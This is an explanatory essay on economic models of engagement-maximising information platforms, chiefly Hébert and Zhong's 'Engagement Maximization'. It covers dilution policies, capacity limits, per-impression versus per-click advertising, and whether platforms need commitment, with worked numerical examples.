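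With two states, we can find the solution on a graph. We plot the expression inside the brackets against $q$ and draw a straight line across the top that touches the curve on both sides of the prior. The two points where it touches give the beliefs with which the user leaves. In the example, the curve has two equal peaks with a dip at 0.5, so the line is horizontal. Lowering the price of information moves the peaks towards 0 and 1, and the user therefore leaves more certain than she would have chosen to be.

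Once she reaches one of these beliefs, the platform cannot gain by keeping her any longer. If it could, it could do better by extending the policy from that belief, so the original distribution would not have been optimal.

### Putting time back in

Hébert and Zhong still have to show that the platform can carry out the solution when the user is free to leave at any moment. They do this with a dilution, but its signal now moves her to one of the beliefs in the optimal distribution $\pi^*$ instead of giving her the full answer. The signal arrives at the constant rate

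$$\alpha^*=\frac{\chi}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[H(q)-H(q_0)\right]} .$$

The rate $\alpha^*$ multiplied by the average information in the signal equals $\chi$, so the policy uses her whole capacity at every moment. The average wait is $1/\alpha^*$, the shortest time in which she could absorb the signal's information.

Because the constraint binds, the signal is worth exactly $\kappa/\alpha^*$ to the user. The chance of receiving it in the next moment is therefore worth as much as she loses by waiting. The wait is memoryless, so this holds however long she has already waited, and she is willing to stay until the signal arrives.

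Dilution looks a lot like the silence that earned the platform nothing, but during a silence the user knows that nothing can arrive. Under dilution, the decisive item could arrive at any moment, and the platform earns from that possibility. In the example, the optimal signal arrives at a rate of about 2.36 and contains about 0.424 nats. It has about a 2.4% chance of arriving in any 0.01 units of time, so she absorbs 0.01 nats on average, compared with none during a silence of the same length.

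The platform can therefore reach the upper limit set by the relaxed problem. This is Theorem 1 of *Engagement Maximization*, and it covers any finite number of states and actions. There are usually other optimal policies too, but none of them leaves the user a surplus. Any policy that earns the maximum must lead to a distribution of beliefs that solves the relaxed problem, and for those distributions the constraint binds. The chain of inequalities then has equal ends:

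$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(q_\tau)-\hat u(q_0)\right]=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(q_\tau)-H(q_0)\right].$$

The first equality means that her gain from a better decision exactly equals the value of the time she spends, so her surplus is zero. The second means that the platform always uses her full capacity. A policy with added silence can satisfy the first equality but not the second.

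Some users, such as the one who was already 80% sure, will not engage with any policy that earns the platform money. Their surplus is zero because they leave at once. But Hébert and Zhong prove in Lemma 2 that the platform can profitably engage any user who would choose to gather some information for herself. The result therefore applies to the people who had something to gain.

### The example in numbers

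In the example, the platform's signals are always of the same accuracy, $p$, and arrive at a rate $\alpha$. The capacity limit requires that

$$\alpha\,\bigl(\ln 2-h(p)\bigr)\le 1 ,$$

so the platform can make its signals more accurate only by making them rarer. The earlier version of *Engagement Maximization* describes this as a choice between breadth and depth. A news feed can cover many topics briefly, so that something relevant to the user soon turns up. Or it can cover a few topics in depth, so that a relevant article tells her more but takes longer to appear.

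Hébert and Zhong work out the user's favourite policy there, along with a second one that is better for the platform. The second uses an accuracy of $4e/(1+4e)$, about 0.916. They use it to show that the user will accept more information than she wants as long as it leaves her some surplus. They do not calculate the platform's best policy numerically, but we can find it from their formulas. The constraint binds when the gain from a better decision equals the cost of the wait:

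$$2p-1=2\bigl(\ln 2-h(p)\bigr).$$

One solution is $p=0.5$, which means no information at all. The only other solution above 0.5 is $p\approx 0.924$.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average wait | Gain from deciding better | Cost of waiting | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's choice | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.462 | 0.222 | 0.24 |
| Intermediate signal | 0.916 | 0.404 | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.02 |
| Platform's choice | 0.924 | 0.424 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0 |

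Since her capacity is 1 and each policy uses all of it, the average wait equals the number of nats she absorbs. The platform's choice therefore earns it almost four times as much as the user's choice. It also reduces her error rate from about 27% to under 8%. But this improvement adds only 0.386 to her payoff, while the longer wait subtracts 0.626, so she loses the 0.24 she would have kept under her own choice.

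The platform can't go any further, because she would never open the site for a signal that was right 95% of the time. That signal would improve her decision by 0.9, but she would lose about 0.99 waiting for it.

Here $\lambda$ is about 1.2, which lowers the price of information in the platform's problem from 2 to 0.8. The platform therefore chooses the policy the user would have chosen if an hour on the site cost her two fifths of what it does.

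The user is indifferent about waiting for the platform's signal. In the last section, the platform could remove this indifference by sending the answer slightly more often. Here it is already using all of her capacity, so it can send the signal more often only by making it slightly less accurate. The intermediate signal, for example, gives her a definite reason to stay and reduces the platform's earnings by only about 5%.

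The capacity limit shortens her average visit from 0.5 units of time to 0.424. Getting the full answer would now take more time than it is worth to her, so she has less to wait for. A platform that earned the same from every minute could not keep her longer by adding periods without information, because the time she is willing to spend is at most half of what she gains from a better decision. No policy that respects her capacity and her freedom to leave can raise that gain above 0.848.

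Hébert and Zhong also recover the unlimited case within this framework by replacing entropy with the decision value, so that $G=H=\hat u$, and setting $\chi=\kappa$. One unit of information is then the amount that improves the user's decision by 1, and it always costs her exactly 1 to absorb. She accepts any amount of information on these terms, so the platform teaches her the full answer. In the two-state example, the formula for $\alpha^*$ again gives a rate of 2.

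### If she paid in money

The loss of 0.24 comes from the way the platform is paid. In the earlier version of *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong point out that a seller who could charge the user a fee would offer the policy she likes best, because she would pay the most for it. A seller who knew her preferences perfectly could charge her 0.24, again leaving her no better off than without information, but she would spend 0.111 units of time on the site instead of 0.424. Compared with the engagement-maximising policy, she would gain 0.626 by waiting less and lose 0.386 by deciding less accurately, and the seller would receive the difference of 0.24.

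*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a seller with many different customers. The seller earns the most by offering every customer the same information process, the one best for a customer with unlimited access, and selling different caps on how much of it they can use. This is unusual for a monopolist, who can often earn more by making the product itself worse for customers who pay less.

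Hébert and Zhong do not conclude that platforms should charge their users. They note that providers that charge for information, such as the *New York Times*, generally have far fewer users than free platforms that rely on advertising, and they do not weigh the smaller audience against the better information that a fee would bring in their model.

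## What does such a platform show, and what does the user come to believe?

An engagement-maximising platform uses up the user's whole surplus, but what she gets in return depends on how the platform earns its money. Hébert and Zhong represent this with the engagement measure $G$ and work out two opposite cases, each of which the March 2025 version of *Engagement Maximization* links to a way of selling advertisements. A platform that earns per impression is paid whenever it displays an advertisement, whether or not the user looks at it. If it spreads advertisements evenly through its content, everything she takes in earns the same amount, so $G=H$. A platform that earns per click is paid only when the advertisement itself holds her attention, so its $G$ counts only what she learns from advertisements.

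The per-impression platform leaves the user better informed about her decision than she wanted to be, while the per-click platform informs her exactly as well as she wanted but shows her enough advertising to use up the rest of her surplus.

### More certain than she would choose to be

When the user in the running example controls her own feed, she stops at a belief of 0.731 or 0.269. Proposition 3 of *Engagement Maximization* implies that she never leaves the platform with either of these beliefs or with any belief between them. More generally, let $Q^a$ be the set of beliefs at which she might stop under her own choice, and $Q^p$ the set at which she might stop under the platform's policy. Then

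$$q\in Q^p\;\Rightarrow\; q\notin \operatorname{Conv}Q^a ,$$

where $\operatorname{Conv}Q^a$ contains every weighted average of the beliefs in $Q^a$. With two states it is an interval, and with more it can be a triangle or a larger solid.

This is because the platform maximises $\hat u-\frac{\kappa}{\chi}H+\lambda G$, and so chooses as if information were less burdensome to the user than it is. The weight $\lambda$ cannot be zero here, because the platform would then choose the user's favourite policy. That policy leaves her a surplus, and no policy that is optimal for the platform does.

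If the platform let the user leave with a belief of 0.6, she would still want more information, and the platform would earn more if she absorbed it, so this policy cannot be optimal. Letting her leave at exactly 0.731 is not optimal either. At that belief, the last bit of information is worth just the effort of absorbing it, so a little more does her almost no harm. Raising the accuracy of the platform's answer from 73.1% to 74.1% lowers her surplus by about 0.0005 but increases the amount of information she absorbs, and therefore the revenue of a platform paid per impression, by 9%.

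Hébert and Zhong list some exceptions. If the user would not look for information even with full control of the feed, the platform cannot push her beyond her own choice. If she would choose to become completely certain, the platform cannot make her belief any more extreme. This happens in the models without a capacity limit, where platforms distort only how long she waits, not what she ends up believing. In the last exception, a technical one, the platform's earnings from further learning drop suddenly at exactly the belief where she would have stopped. Assuming that $G$ is smooth rules this out.

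How far the per-impression platform can shift a user's belief depends on her prior. Solving the participation constraint for different priors gives the following beliefs when she leaves the platform.

| Belief in R on arrival | Beliefs on leaving, user's choice | Beliefs on leaving, platform's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 or 0.731 | 0.076 or 0.924 |
| 0.6 | 0.269 or 0.731 | 0.15 or 0.85 |
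| 0.7 | 0.269 or 0.731 | 0.24 or 0.76 |

When a user arrives more certain, her own stopping points stay the same, but the platform's stopping points move inwards because she has less surplus for it to use. Users who arrive undecided therefore end up the most certain. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about recommendation algorithms, which is that they draw people further towards views they already lean to.

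### When everything she learns earns money

To separate useful from useless content, Hébert and Zhong split the state of the world into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The user's decision depends only on $x_1$. In the example of the two flats, $x_1$ could be which flat is damp and $x_2$ whether a certain brand of mattress is comfortable. They assume that the two parts are independent, so she learns nothing about the damp by learning about the mattress, and that $H$ is the negative of Shannon entropy.

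Proposition 4 shows that the per-impression platform has an optimal policy that teaches the user only about damp, even though it would earn just as much from teaching her about mattresses.

The proof takes any policy that reveals something about both and removes whatever it reveals about the mattress. Her decision is as good as before, but she has less to absorb, so the participation constraint now has some slack. The platform can use that slack to give her more information about damp, which she will accept because she values it at least a little.

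At the platform's optimum, the amount of information the user absorbs is proportional to the improvement in her decision, and so is the platform's revenue. She will spend only as much time as that improvement is worth to her, so the platform can hold her longer only by improving her decision more. A platform paid per impression therefore improves her decision as much as it can without driving her away, even though it has no interest in her choosing well.

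Hébert and Zhong call the resulting policy "narrow but deep" because everything she learns is about damp and comes in rare, large pieces. Most items in her feed may still be irrelevant, but they teach her nothing.

The assumption about Shannon entropy matters because it makes a signal about damp alone the easiest way for her to learn about damp. Under some other measures of information, irrelevant detail could make the relevant part easier to absorb, much as an anecdote can make a statistic easier to follow. The platform might include some for that reason.

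### When only the advertising earns money

The per-click platform earns nothing from what she learns about damp, but it has to tell her something about it, because otherwise she would not sit through the mattress advertisements. It therefore has to decide how much to tell her.

The platform can add advertising until it has used up her surplus from the useful information. Each nat of advertising takes her one unit of time to absorb and so lowers her payoff by 2. The platform therefore chooses the useful information that gives her the largest surplus, because that leaves the most room for advertising. By definition, this is the policy she would choose for herself. An answer that is right 60% of the time would leave her a surplus of about 0.16 before any advertising, enough for 0.08 nats, and so would one that is right 85% of the time. Her favourite answer, right 73.1% of the time, leaves 0.24,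 enough for 0.12 nats.

This is Proposition 5. When $G$ depends only on $x_2$, the platform has an optimal policy that gives her exactly the information about $x_1$ that she would have chosen, together with separate information about $x_2$. The proof relies on both assumptions from the last case. When the two parts of the state are independent and Shannon entropy measures information, a signal that combines them contains at least as much information as two separate signals that tell her the same things. The platform therefore gains nothing by tying them together, and its problem splits in two:

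$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u-\tfrac{\kappa}{\chi}H\right]}_{\text{information about }x_1}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda G-\tfrac{\kappa}{\chi}H\right]}_{\text{information about }x_2}.$$

The part about $x_1$ is the user's own decision problem. The platform's discount on information applies only to advertising, so the user would not choose this policy for herself, whatever her delay cost.

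In the example, the relevant information takes her 0.111 units of time on average and improves her decision by 0.462. Subtracting the time it takes leaves 0.240, which the platform uses up with $0.240/2=0.120$ units of advertising. Her total wait is

$$0.111+0.120=0.231,\qquad\text{and her surplus is}\qquad 0.462-2\times 0.231=0 .$$

Slightly more than half of what she absorbs is advertising. She makes the same choice about the flat, with the same chance of error, as she would have if she had run the feed herself, but takes about twice as long.

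Proposition 3 still holds for this user, although she is no more certain about the damp than she wanted to be. If she had chosen what to learn, she would have learned nothing about the mattress. She now leaves with an opinion about it, so her beliefs are outside the range she would have chosen.

Hébert and Zhong point out in the March 2025 version that skipping the advertisements would not bring the user the useful information any sooner, because the platform decides when it arrives. Absorbing the advertisements therefore leaves her no worse off than ignoring them, and the model assumes that she absorbs them.

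This assumption matters more than the earlier one about an indifferent user staying on the platform. In that case, the platform could give her a definite reason to stay by making its policy slightly more generous. But cutting back on advertisements would not give her a reason to look at the remaining ones, and if she ignored them all, the per-click platform would earn nothing. Hébert and Zhong answer that platforms make advertisements hard to tell apart from useful content, as in "stealth marketing", so she has to process an item to know which it is. That is plausible for sponsored posts in a feed, but less so for a banner at the edge of the page.

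### Platforms that earn in both ways

Most platforms probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and Hébert and Zhong suggest modelling them with a $G$ that adds a payment for attention to advertisements to the payment for everything she absorbs. They don't solve this mixed case, but it is easy to do so in the example. Suppose each nat about the damp earns the platform 1 and each nat of advertising earns $1+b$. The participation constraint fixes how much advertising goes with an answer of accuracy $p$, and the best accuracy then satisfies

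$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1+\frac{1}{b},$$

as long as this leaves room for any advertising at all. It does so only if $b$ is above about 0.67. Below that, the platform behaves exactly like one that earns per impression, because extra information about damp keeps her there long enough to make up for its lower price. As $b$ grows, the accuracy falls towards the 73.1% she would have chosen.

| | Accuracy | Relevant information | Advertising | Total wait | Gain from deciding better | Surplus |
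|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's choice | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.462 | 0.24 |
| All learning earns the same | 0.924 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Advertising earns double ($b=1$) | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.053 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Only advertising earns | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.462 | 0 |

The user is equally well off under all three of the platform's policies, so she has no reason to care how it earns its money. Anyone else affected by her decision would prefer the platform that earns the same from everything she learns, because she makes the fewest mistakes when she uses it.

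The mixed formula still relies on the assumption that advertising is irrelevant to her decision. That assumption would not hold for a damp survey advertisement, because she might learn something about the flats from it. She would then resent the advertisement less, and the platform could show her more advertising of that kind.

### A teacher and a student who only wants to pass

Hébert and Zhong apply the same mathematics to a teacher and a student, an example they credit to the economist Emir Kamenica. The student cares only about passing a test and would rather be doing something else. The teacher chooses what to teach and when, but doesn't set the test. The test has one question with two possible answers, and the student scores +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. The course also covers a second question that won't be on the test.

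If the student studied alone, he would stop once he had a 73.1% chance of answering the test question correctly, and would learn nothing about the second question, which covers the rest of the course. A teacher who values all learning equally teaches only what is on the test, and raises that chance to 92.4%. A teacher who cares only about the rest of the course gives the student exactly the test preparation he wanted and adds as much other material as he will tolerate. If this teacher scores the second question in the same way as the test, the student has a 74.0% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 50% if he studies alone.

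Neither teacher leaves the student better off, by his own standards, than if he had guessed. But most people would not call either teacher exploitative, because we usually think students should learn more than they feel like learning. Other people may also benefit. Suppose the student is training as a nurse, and a future patient benefits as much as he does when he knows the right answer. If the student's own choice is replaced by the policy of the teacher who values all learning, the student loses 0.24 and the patient gains 0.386, for a combined gain of 0.146.

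A policy that gives the learner "too much" information does so only relative to what the learner wants. Whether the extra information is wasted depends on whether anyone else benefits from the learner's knowledge. The same is true of a platform's users when their decisions affect other people, as when they read about a vaccine or an election, but it applies less clearly when they see mattress advertisements.

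### Rabbit holes, clickbait and polarisation

In the March 2025 version of *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong wrote that the per-impression case "rationalizes" the rabbit holes and polarisation that critics blame on recommendation algorithms. In the accepted version, they more carefully write only that the result "echoes" the observation that algorithms lead people down rabbit holes, and the sentence no longer mentions polarisation.

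The softer wording is right because the model does produce rabbit holes in the paper's loose sense of in-depth content on fewer topics than the user would like. In everyday use, the term usually also suggests that people come to believe false or fanatical things, which the model's users don't. "Extreme" beliefs in Proposition 3 are beliefs far from where the user would have stopped, and when all learning benefits her, this means she is justifiably more certain. Someone who leaves 92.4% sure is right 92.4% of the time. Fewer users leave with the wrong answer than if they had chosen for themselves, although those who do are more confident in their mistake.

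The model doesn't predict more disagreement either. Suppose two users start with a belief of 0.5, want to know the same fact and receive separate signals. If each controls her own feed, they end up on opposite sides 39% of the time, with beliefs 0.46 apart. On the per-impression platform, they end up on opposite sides 14% of the time, but with beliefs 0.85 apart. The average distance between them, counting the times they agree, falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

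Explaining a feed that favours what the user already believes requires a different assumption, that the user and the platform start from different priors. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh assume this in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, where each side also knows the other's prior. The platform then often begins with news that could confirm the user's view, which they call "catering to the bias". Suppose the user thinks a state is 80% likely and the platform thinks it is 50% likely. She values a promise to tell her as soon as that state is confirmed, while the platform expects to have to keep that promise only half the time. If the user is more patient than the platform, the platform always caters to her bias at some stage, but if the platform is more patient, it does so only if their priors are far enough apart.

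Even this feed isn't quite partisan, because it confirms a user's view only if that view is true, and she grows less sure of it the longer she waits for confirmation. Saeedi and colleagues also compare personalised feeds with a single feed for users of differing beliefs. They find some polarisation in both, and personalisation doesn't clearly increase it. Users of the personalised feeds wait longer but leave only once they know the truth, whereas some users of the shared feed may leave with partial information.

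Clickbait fits the model less well than stealth marketing does. A clickbait headline promises more than the article delivers, and it works on people who expect too much. The user in Proposition 5 correctly expects about half of what she absorbs to be advertising, and she stays because the other half is just enough to make staying worthwhile. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) studies something closer to what people usually mean by clickbait. In its model, creators compete for engagement and can invest in quality, in tricks, or in both, and ranking content by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending it at random. The tricks come from competition between creators, which Hébert and Zhong leave out by letting the platform control all the information directly.

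The same caution applies to sensational news. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, observe that online outlets increasingly find their readers through social media, which strengthens the incentive to capture attention with sensationalised stories. In the model, the dilution policy's rare, large signals change the user's mind because they are strong evidence. A rational reader who knew that an outlet exaggerated would discount its headlines and barely change her beliefs, so sensationalised stories should not be equated with those signals.

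## Does the platform have to be able to bind itself?

So far, the platform has announced an information policy at the start and kept to it. A real platform may not be able to make users believe such a promise, a problem economists call a lack of *commitment*. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong give the example of a recommendation algorithm that a company designs to offer reliable, wide-ranging content. Further training on users' behaviour may then teach the algorithm to steer people into niche topics, because this raises engagement in the short run.

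Suppose the platform promises a user with a belief of 0.5 the full answer after half a unit of time. When the half unit is up, she knows no more than when she arrived, and she cannot recover the time she has spent. The answer is still worth 1 to her, so she would wait another half unit for it. The platform can therefore postpone the answer, and it can do so again half a unit later. A rational user foresees this, so she never opens the site.

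A platform that cannot make believable promises about what it will disclose later might be expected to give users something useful now, which would protect them. Something similar happens in a related model. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies an adviser who wants to influence when someone else acts, such as a pharmaceutical company whose trials inform the US Food and Drug Administration. An adviser who wants a delay does best by promising to disclose everything later, but without commitment the promise is credible only if the adviser's bias is small. An adviser who wants early action would prefer to stay quiet but, unable to commit to silence, discloses everything immediately.

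An engagement-maximising platform, by contrast, can do just as well without commitment.

### Why the surplus has to stay at zero

A platform that earns from a user's time can take any surplus she has at the start by making her wait longer. If it is free to change its plans, it can do the same at any later moment. Under the fixed-date policy, her surplus is zero when she arrives but grows as the date approaches. After 0.25 units of time, she is another 0.25 units away from an answer worth 1, so continuing is worth 0.5 more to her than leaving. Just before the date, the difference is almost 1. The platform could take this surplus by delaying the answer, so its promise to deliver on the date is not believable.

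Under a dilution, the user's surplus is still zero however long she has waited, so the platform has nothing to take from her. If it reconsidered its policy, it would face the same problem as when she arrived, and the same policy would still be optimal.

Theorem 2 of *Engagement Maximization* extends this reasoning to users with limited capacity and to any engagement measure $G$. A platform without commitment can earn as much as one with it. Under a mild condition, an optimal policy is credible if and only if, at every moment $t$ before the user leaves,

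$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(q_\tau)-\kappa(\tau-t)\mid\text{everything seen up to }t\right]=\hat u(q_t).$$

The left side is what she expects from continuing, and the right side is what she gets by acting now.

To see why zero surplus is enough, suppose the platform could earn more by switching to a new policy once the user reached a certain belief. She would accept any new policy that left her with a surplus of at least zero, and the old one gave her no more than that. The platform could therefore have earned more by planning the switch from the start, without driving her away, so the original policy was not optimal.

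Zero surplus is also necessary. If the user had some surplus left at a later moment, the platform could use it up then, as it would at the start, by sometimes sending the full truth instead of its planned signals. The mild condition, that the platform still gains something from telling the full truth to users who are about to leave, guarantees that the platform would benefit from doing this.

### What a waiting user can believe

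Hébert and Zhong use this result to work out which beliefs a user can hold while she waits. They call the beliefs at which she leaves under the optimal policy *decisive*. For any other belief $q$, they calculate what she would gain by continuing until she reached one of the decisive beliefs:

$$v(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\hat u(q')-\hat u(q)-\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\bigl(H(q')-H(q)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\pi'$ is a distribution over the decisive beliefs whose average is $q$. A belief is *suspensive* if $v(q)$ is at least zero, and *strictly suspensive* if it is above zero. (With many states and actions, several distributions may have the right average. A belief then counts as suspensive if the best of them gives at least zero, and as strictly suspensive only if even the worst gives more than zero.)

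Suppose the user in the running example has a capacity of 1 and starts with a belief of 0.4 in R. A platform that earns the same from everything she learns would have her leave when her belief reaches about 0.15 or 0.85. Between these beliefs, her surplus from continuing is as follows.

| Belief in R | Surplus from continuing | Can she hold it while waiting, if the platform has commitment? | And if it does not? |
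|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.08 | No | No |
| 0.4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.08 | No | No |

At a belief of 0.3, the signals on offer are worth less than the time they take, so she leaves. More generally, Proposition 6 shows that under any optimal policy, a user who is still waiting has a suspensive belief, which in this example means one between 0.4 and 0.6.

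A belief of 0.5 is possible only if the platform can bind itself. Under the original plan, a user at 0.5 would absorb another 0.270 nats before leaving. A platform that could start afresh would instead have her leave at 0.076 or 0.924, after absorbing 0.424 nats. It would therefore abandon the plan, and her surplus of 0.16 would vanish. At 0.4, she foresees this and leaves, because the chance of that surplus was part of her reason to stay. Proposition 8 rules out strictly suspensive beliefs in any credible policy, under the same mild condition as before.

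Only the beliefs 0.4 and 0.6 remain. The user favours a different action at each but is equally unsure at both. In Hébert and Zhong's phrase, a waiting user must stay "as uncertain as" she was at the start.

The dilution satisfies this by keeping her belief at 0.4. Her belief can also jump back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, at a frequency determined by the capacity limit and the martingale property. While it is at 0.4, signals that move it to 0.15 arrive at a rate of about 4 per unit of time, and signals that move it to 0.6 at about 5. At 0.6, the rates are the same in the opposite direction. On average, she changes her mind 1.25 times before leaving and waits a quarter of a unit, exactly as long as under the dilution, so she ends up no better off.

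A user who starts at 0.5 cannot go back and forth like this, because every other belief leaves her less uncertain. For her, the dilution is the only optimal policy, whether or not the platform can commit.

When the platform earns only from advertising, credibility also restricts the order in which the user sees useful information and advertising. Hébert and Zhong show that the permitted beliefs then form curves, along which her opinions about the useful question and the advertised product change together. In the example of the damp flat, the platform's policy contains 0.120 nats of advertising. If she becomes 60% sure which flat is damp while she is still waiting, she must already have absorbed about 0.080 nats of it. If she had absorbed less, too much advertising would remain and she would leave, whereas if she had absorbed more, she would have a surplus, which the platform would use up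 by adding advertisements.

### Giving the answer in instalments

A platform that earns less and less from each extra minute would rather give users the information on a fixed date than dilute it, but users did not believe the promise of a fixed date. Koh and Sanguanmoo show in Theorem 4 of *Attention Capture* that this platform does not need commitment either, as long as it gives users some information along the way.

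The slides illustrate this with a user who gives one of two states a probability of 1/3. She loses 1 if she chooses wrongly and 1/9 for each period she waits, and the platform wants to give her the answer in period 3. If it kept silent until then, after two periods she would be one period away from an answer worth 1/3. Subtracting the 1/9 she would lose by waiting leaves a surplus of 2/9, so the platform would postpone the answer. Instead of keeping silent, it therefore lets her beliefs spread out in steps.

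| Periods waited | Possible beliefs | Expected loss if she acts now | Cost of waiting until period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/9 |
| 1 | 2/9 or 7/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 or 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are equal in every row, so she is always indifferent between leaving and waiting for the answer. The martingale property gives the probabilities. In the first period, her belief moves from 1/3 to 2/9 with probability 4/5 and to 7/9 with probability 1/5, so its expected value stays at 1/3. In the second, with probability 6/7 she becomes more confident in the state she already favours, and otherwise her opinion reverses. In the third, she learns the truth.

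The platform can never gain by drawing up a new schedule. After two periods, for example, the rest of the answer is worth only 1/9 to the user, so she will not wait more than one further period for it.

The method works because the platform cannot take information back. If it paid her 1/9 in cash after the first period instead of giving her a clue, she would still know nothing, and the full answer would still be worth 1/3 to her. The platform could then recover the cash by charging her for the answer, or make her wait longer for it. A clue permanently improves the decision she would make if she left, so giving it early limits how much time the platform can later demand for the rest.

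This gives partial clues a purpose they lacked when the platform could bind itself, which is to make the schedule believable. They have no other effect, so the time she leaves, what she finally knows, and her surplus at the start all stay the same.

In continuous time, the instalments become a steady movement in belief with occasional reversals. The user who starts at 0.5 and expects the answer at time 1/2 must have a belief of either $0.5+t$ or $0.5-t$ at time $t$. At time 0.25, she is 75% sure of one state. Over the next 0.01 units of time, she will most likely become about 76% sure, but there is a 2% chance that she switches to being about 75% sure of the other state. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong call such reversals "plot twists" in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024).

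Their paper also shows when a platform needs informative messages to remain credible. If the platform's payoff is convex in time and the user's delay cost is constant, it doesn't need them. Under the best simple policy, in which the platform tells the user only whether to continue or stop, she is already indifferent between the two at every moment. If both sides instead dislike uncertainty about how long the wait will be, nobody leaves during an initial period, and the platform needs to send informative messages in that period. A rational user might therefore see a series of reversals on one platform and long stretches of nothing relevant on another, without gaining from either.

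### How demanding the two tests are

Koh and Sanguanmoo test whether the platform, at any point a user might reach, could do better with a completely new schedule. Hébert and Zhong use the same test for the platform and add one for the user, which is that when she leaves, she must not want to continue even if she could now choose all her information herself. They call a policy that passes both tests a *strongly subgame-perfect equilibrium*. An ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium requires only that neither side can gain by changing its plan at any point, given how the other will respond. Hébert and Zhong's tests overstate what each side could gain, so a policy that passes them is also an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium.

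The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* argued that commitment was unnecessary, but without a formal definition of equilibrium in continuous time. The 2026 version supplies the definition and the proof, but does not settle whether the platform earns less in other equilibria, if any exist. Theorem 2 therefore shows that a lack of commitment need not help the user, but does not rule out that it could.

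The two lines of work agree, but they are also less independent than they were, since Koh and colleagues cite a 2026 version of *Attention Capture* that lists Zhong as a third author.

### A platform that already knows the answer

The theorems assume the platform chooses its policy without knowing the state. But a review site may well know which flat is damp, and its choice of policy could then reveal this before the site sends any signal.

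The earlier policy for users who start 80% sure of R immediately confirms R to three quarters of those for whom it is true. Visits under this policy last 0.2 units on average across both states, but only 0.125 units if the state is R. Under plain dilution, the average is 0.2 units in either state. A platform that knew the state was R would therefore want to switch to plain dilution.

The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* argues that the platform would keep to its policy even if it could not bind itself. Hébert and Zhong describe an equilibrium in which the platform offers the same policy whatever it knows about the true state. If it offered anything else, the user would take the change as a sign of the state, become certain and leave at once. This holds even under D1, a common refinement of equilibrium in which the user attributes the change to the kind of platform with the most to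 gain from it. In the example, that is the platform that knows the state is R.

In ordinary persuasion, an informed sender may want to reveal the truth. For example, the owner of a dry flat wants buyers to know that it is dry. But a platform paid for engagement never wants its users to become certain immediately, whatever the truth is.

The argument is informal, and it assumes that a surprising policy makes the user completely certain. A smaller change in her belief would not always deter the platform. If the switch to a plain dilution raised her belief in R only from 0.8 to 0.85, the platform could still hold her for 0.15 units on average, which is more than 0.125.

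### What the user still has to trust

In all these results, the platform can change its plans for future signals, but it cannot misrepresent the current one. The user knows how likely each signal is in each state, and that the platform will show her whatever signal its current policy produces.

A dilution requires the user to trust the platform a lot. She sees nothing relevant most of the time, so she cannot tell whether the platform has found nothing or has found the decisive review and hidden it. A platform paid for her time would prefer to hide it, because she would then keep waiting.

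Economists have studied similar problems in which the sender wants the receiver to take a particular action, and their results differ. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) consider a sender who gathers evidence privately and chooses which verifiable findings to disclose to a receiver who does not know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, this sender does as well as one with full commitment, because the receiver allows for the selective disclosure. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in secret. This sender does worse than with full commitment if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the number of extra experiments and the sender could benefit from choosing among the results.

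Neither paper is about engagement, and the more favourable result may not carry over to it. Arieli and Stewart consider a sender who may be unable to run any experiments, so silence doesn't prove that the sender is hiding something. The sender is then deterred from hiding its findings only if silence leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least. But under a dilution, silence keeps the user waiting, which is what a platform paid for her time wants most. If the platform could hide the answer without being caught, she would have no reason to wait for it.

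## When do limits on the signals let users keep the benefit?

An engagement-maximising platform relies on changing the user's belief all at once. In the running example, with a capacity of 1, a user whose belief starts at 0.5 waits for a signal that moves it straight to 0.924 or 0.076. Hébert and Zhong prove that, with two states, a platform that can only shift her belief a little at a time can do no better than offer her the feed she would have chosen for herself. Her surplus can then rise from zero to 0.24, the most that any policy could give her. But this protection fails if the platform can profit from filler.

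### Why the decisive signal must be sudden

The platform could instead send a steady stream of small clues that uses the user's full capacity and aims for the same final beliefs as before. If she stayed to the end, she would learn as much and wait as long, on average, as under the dilution. But her belief would now move without gaps, so it would have to pass 0.731 on its way to 0.924. She would stop at 0.731 even if she controlled the feed, so she would leave before the platform could teach her the rest.

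Under the dilution, her belief stays at 0.5, where leaving is worth nothing, until the signal arrives and moves it straight to 0.924, so she never holds a belief of 0.731. By then she knows more than she wanted to, but she can't recover the time she spent waiting.

With two states, every optimal policy must skip the intermediate beliefs in this way. A user waits only while her belief is suspensive, meaning that the signals still to come are worth at least the time they take. When she leaves, her belief is more extreme than she would have chosen. She would leave early if she held one of the beliefs in between, so her belief has to jump past them.

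Only the last change in a user's belief has to be a jump. If she starts at 0.4, a per-impression platform that can bind itself may first let her belief move gradually between 0.4 and 0.6, as long as her belief finally jumps from that range to 0.15 or 0.85.

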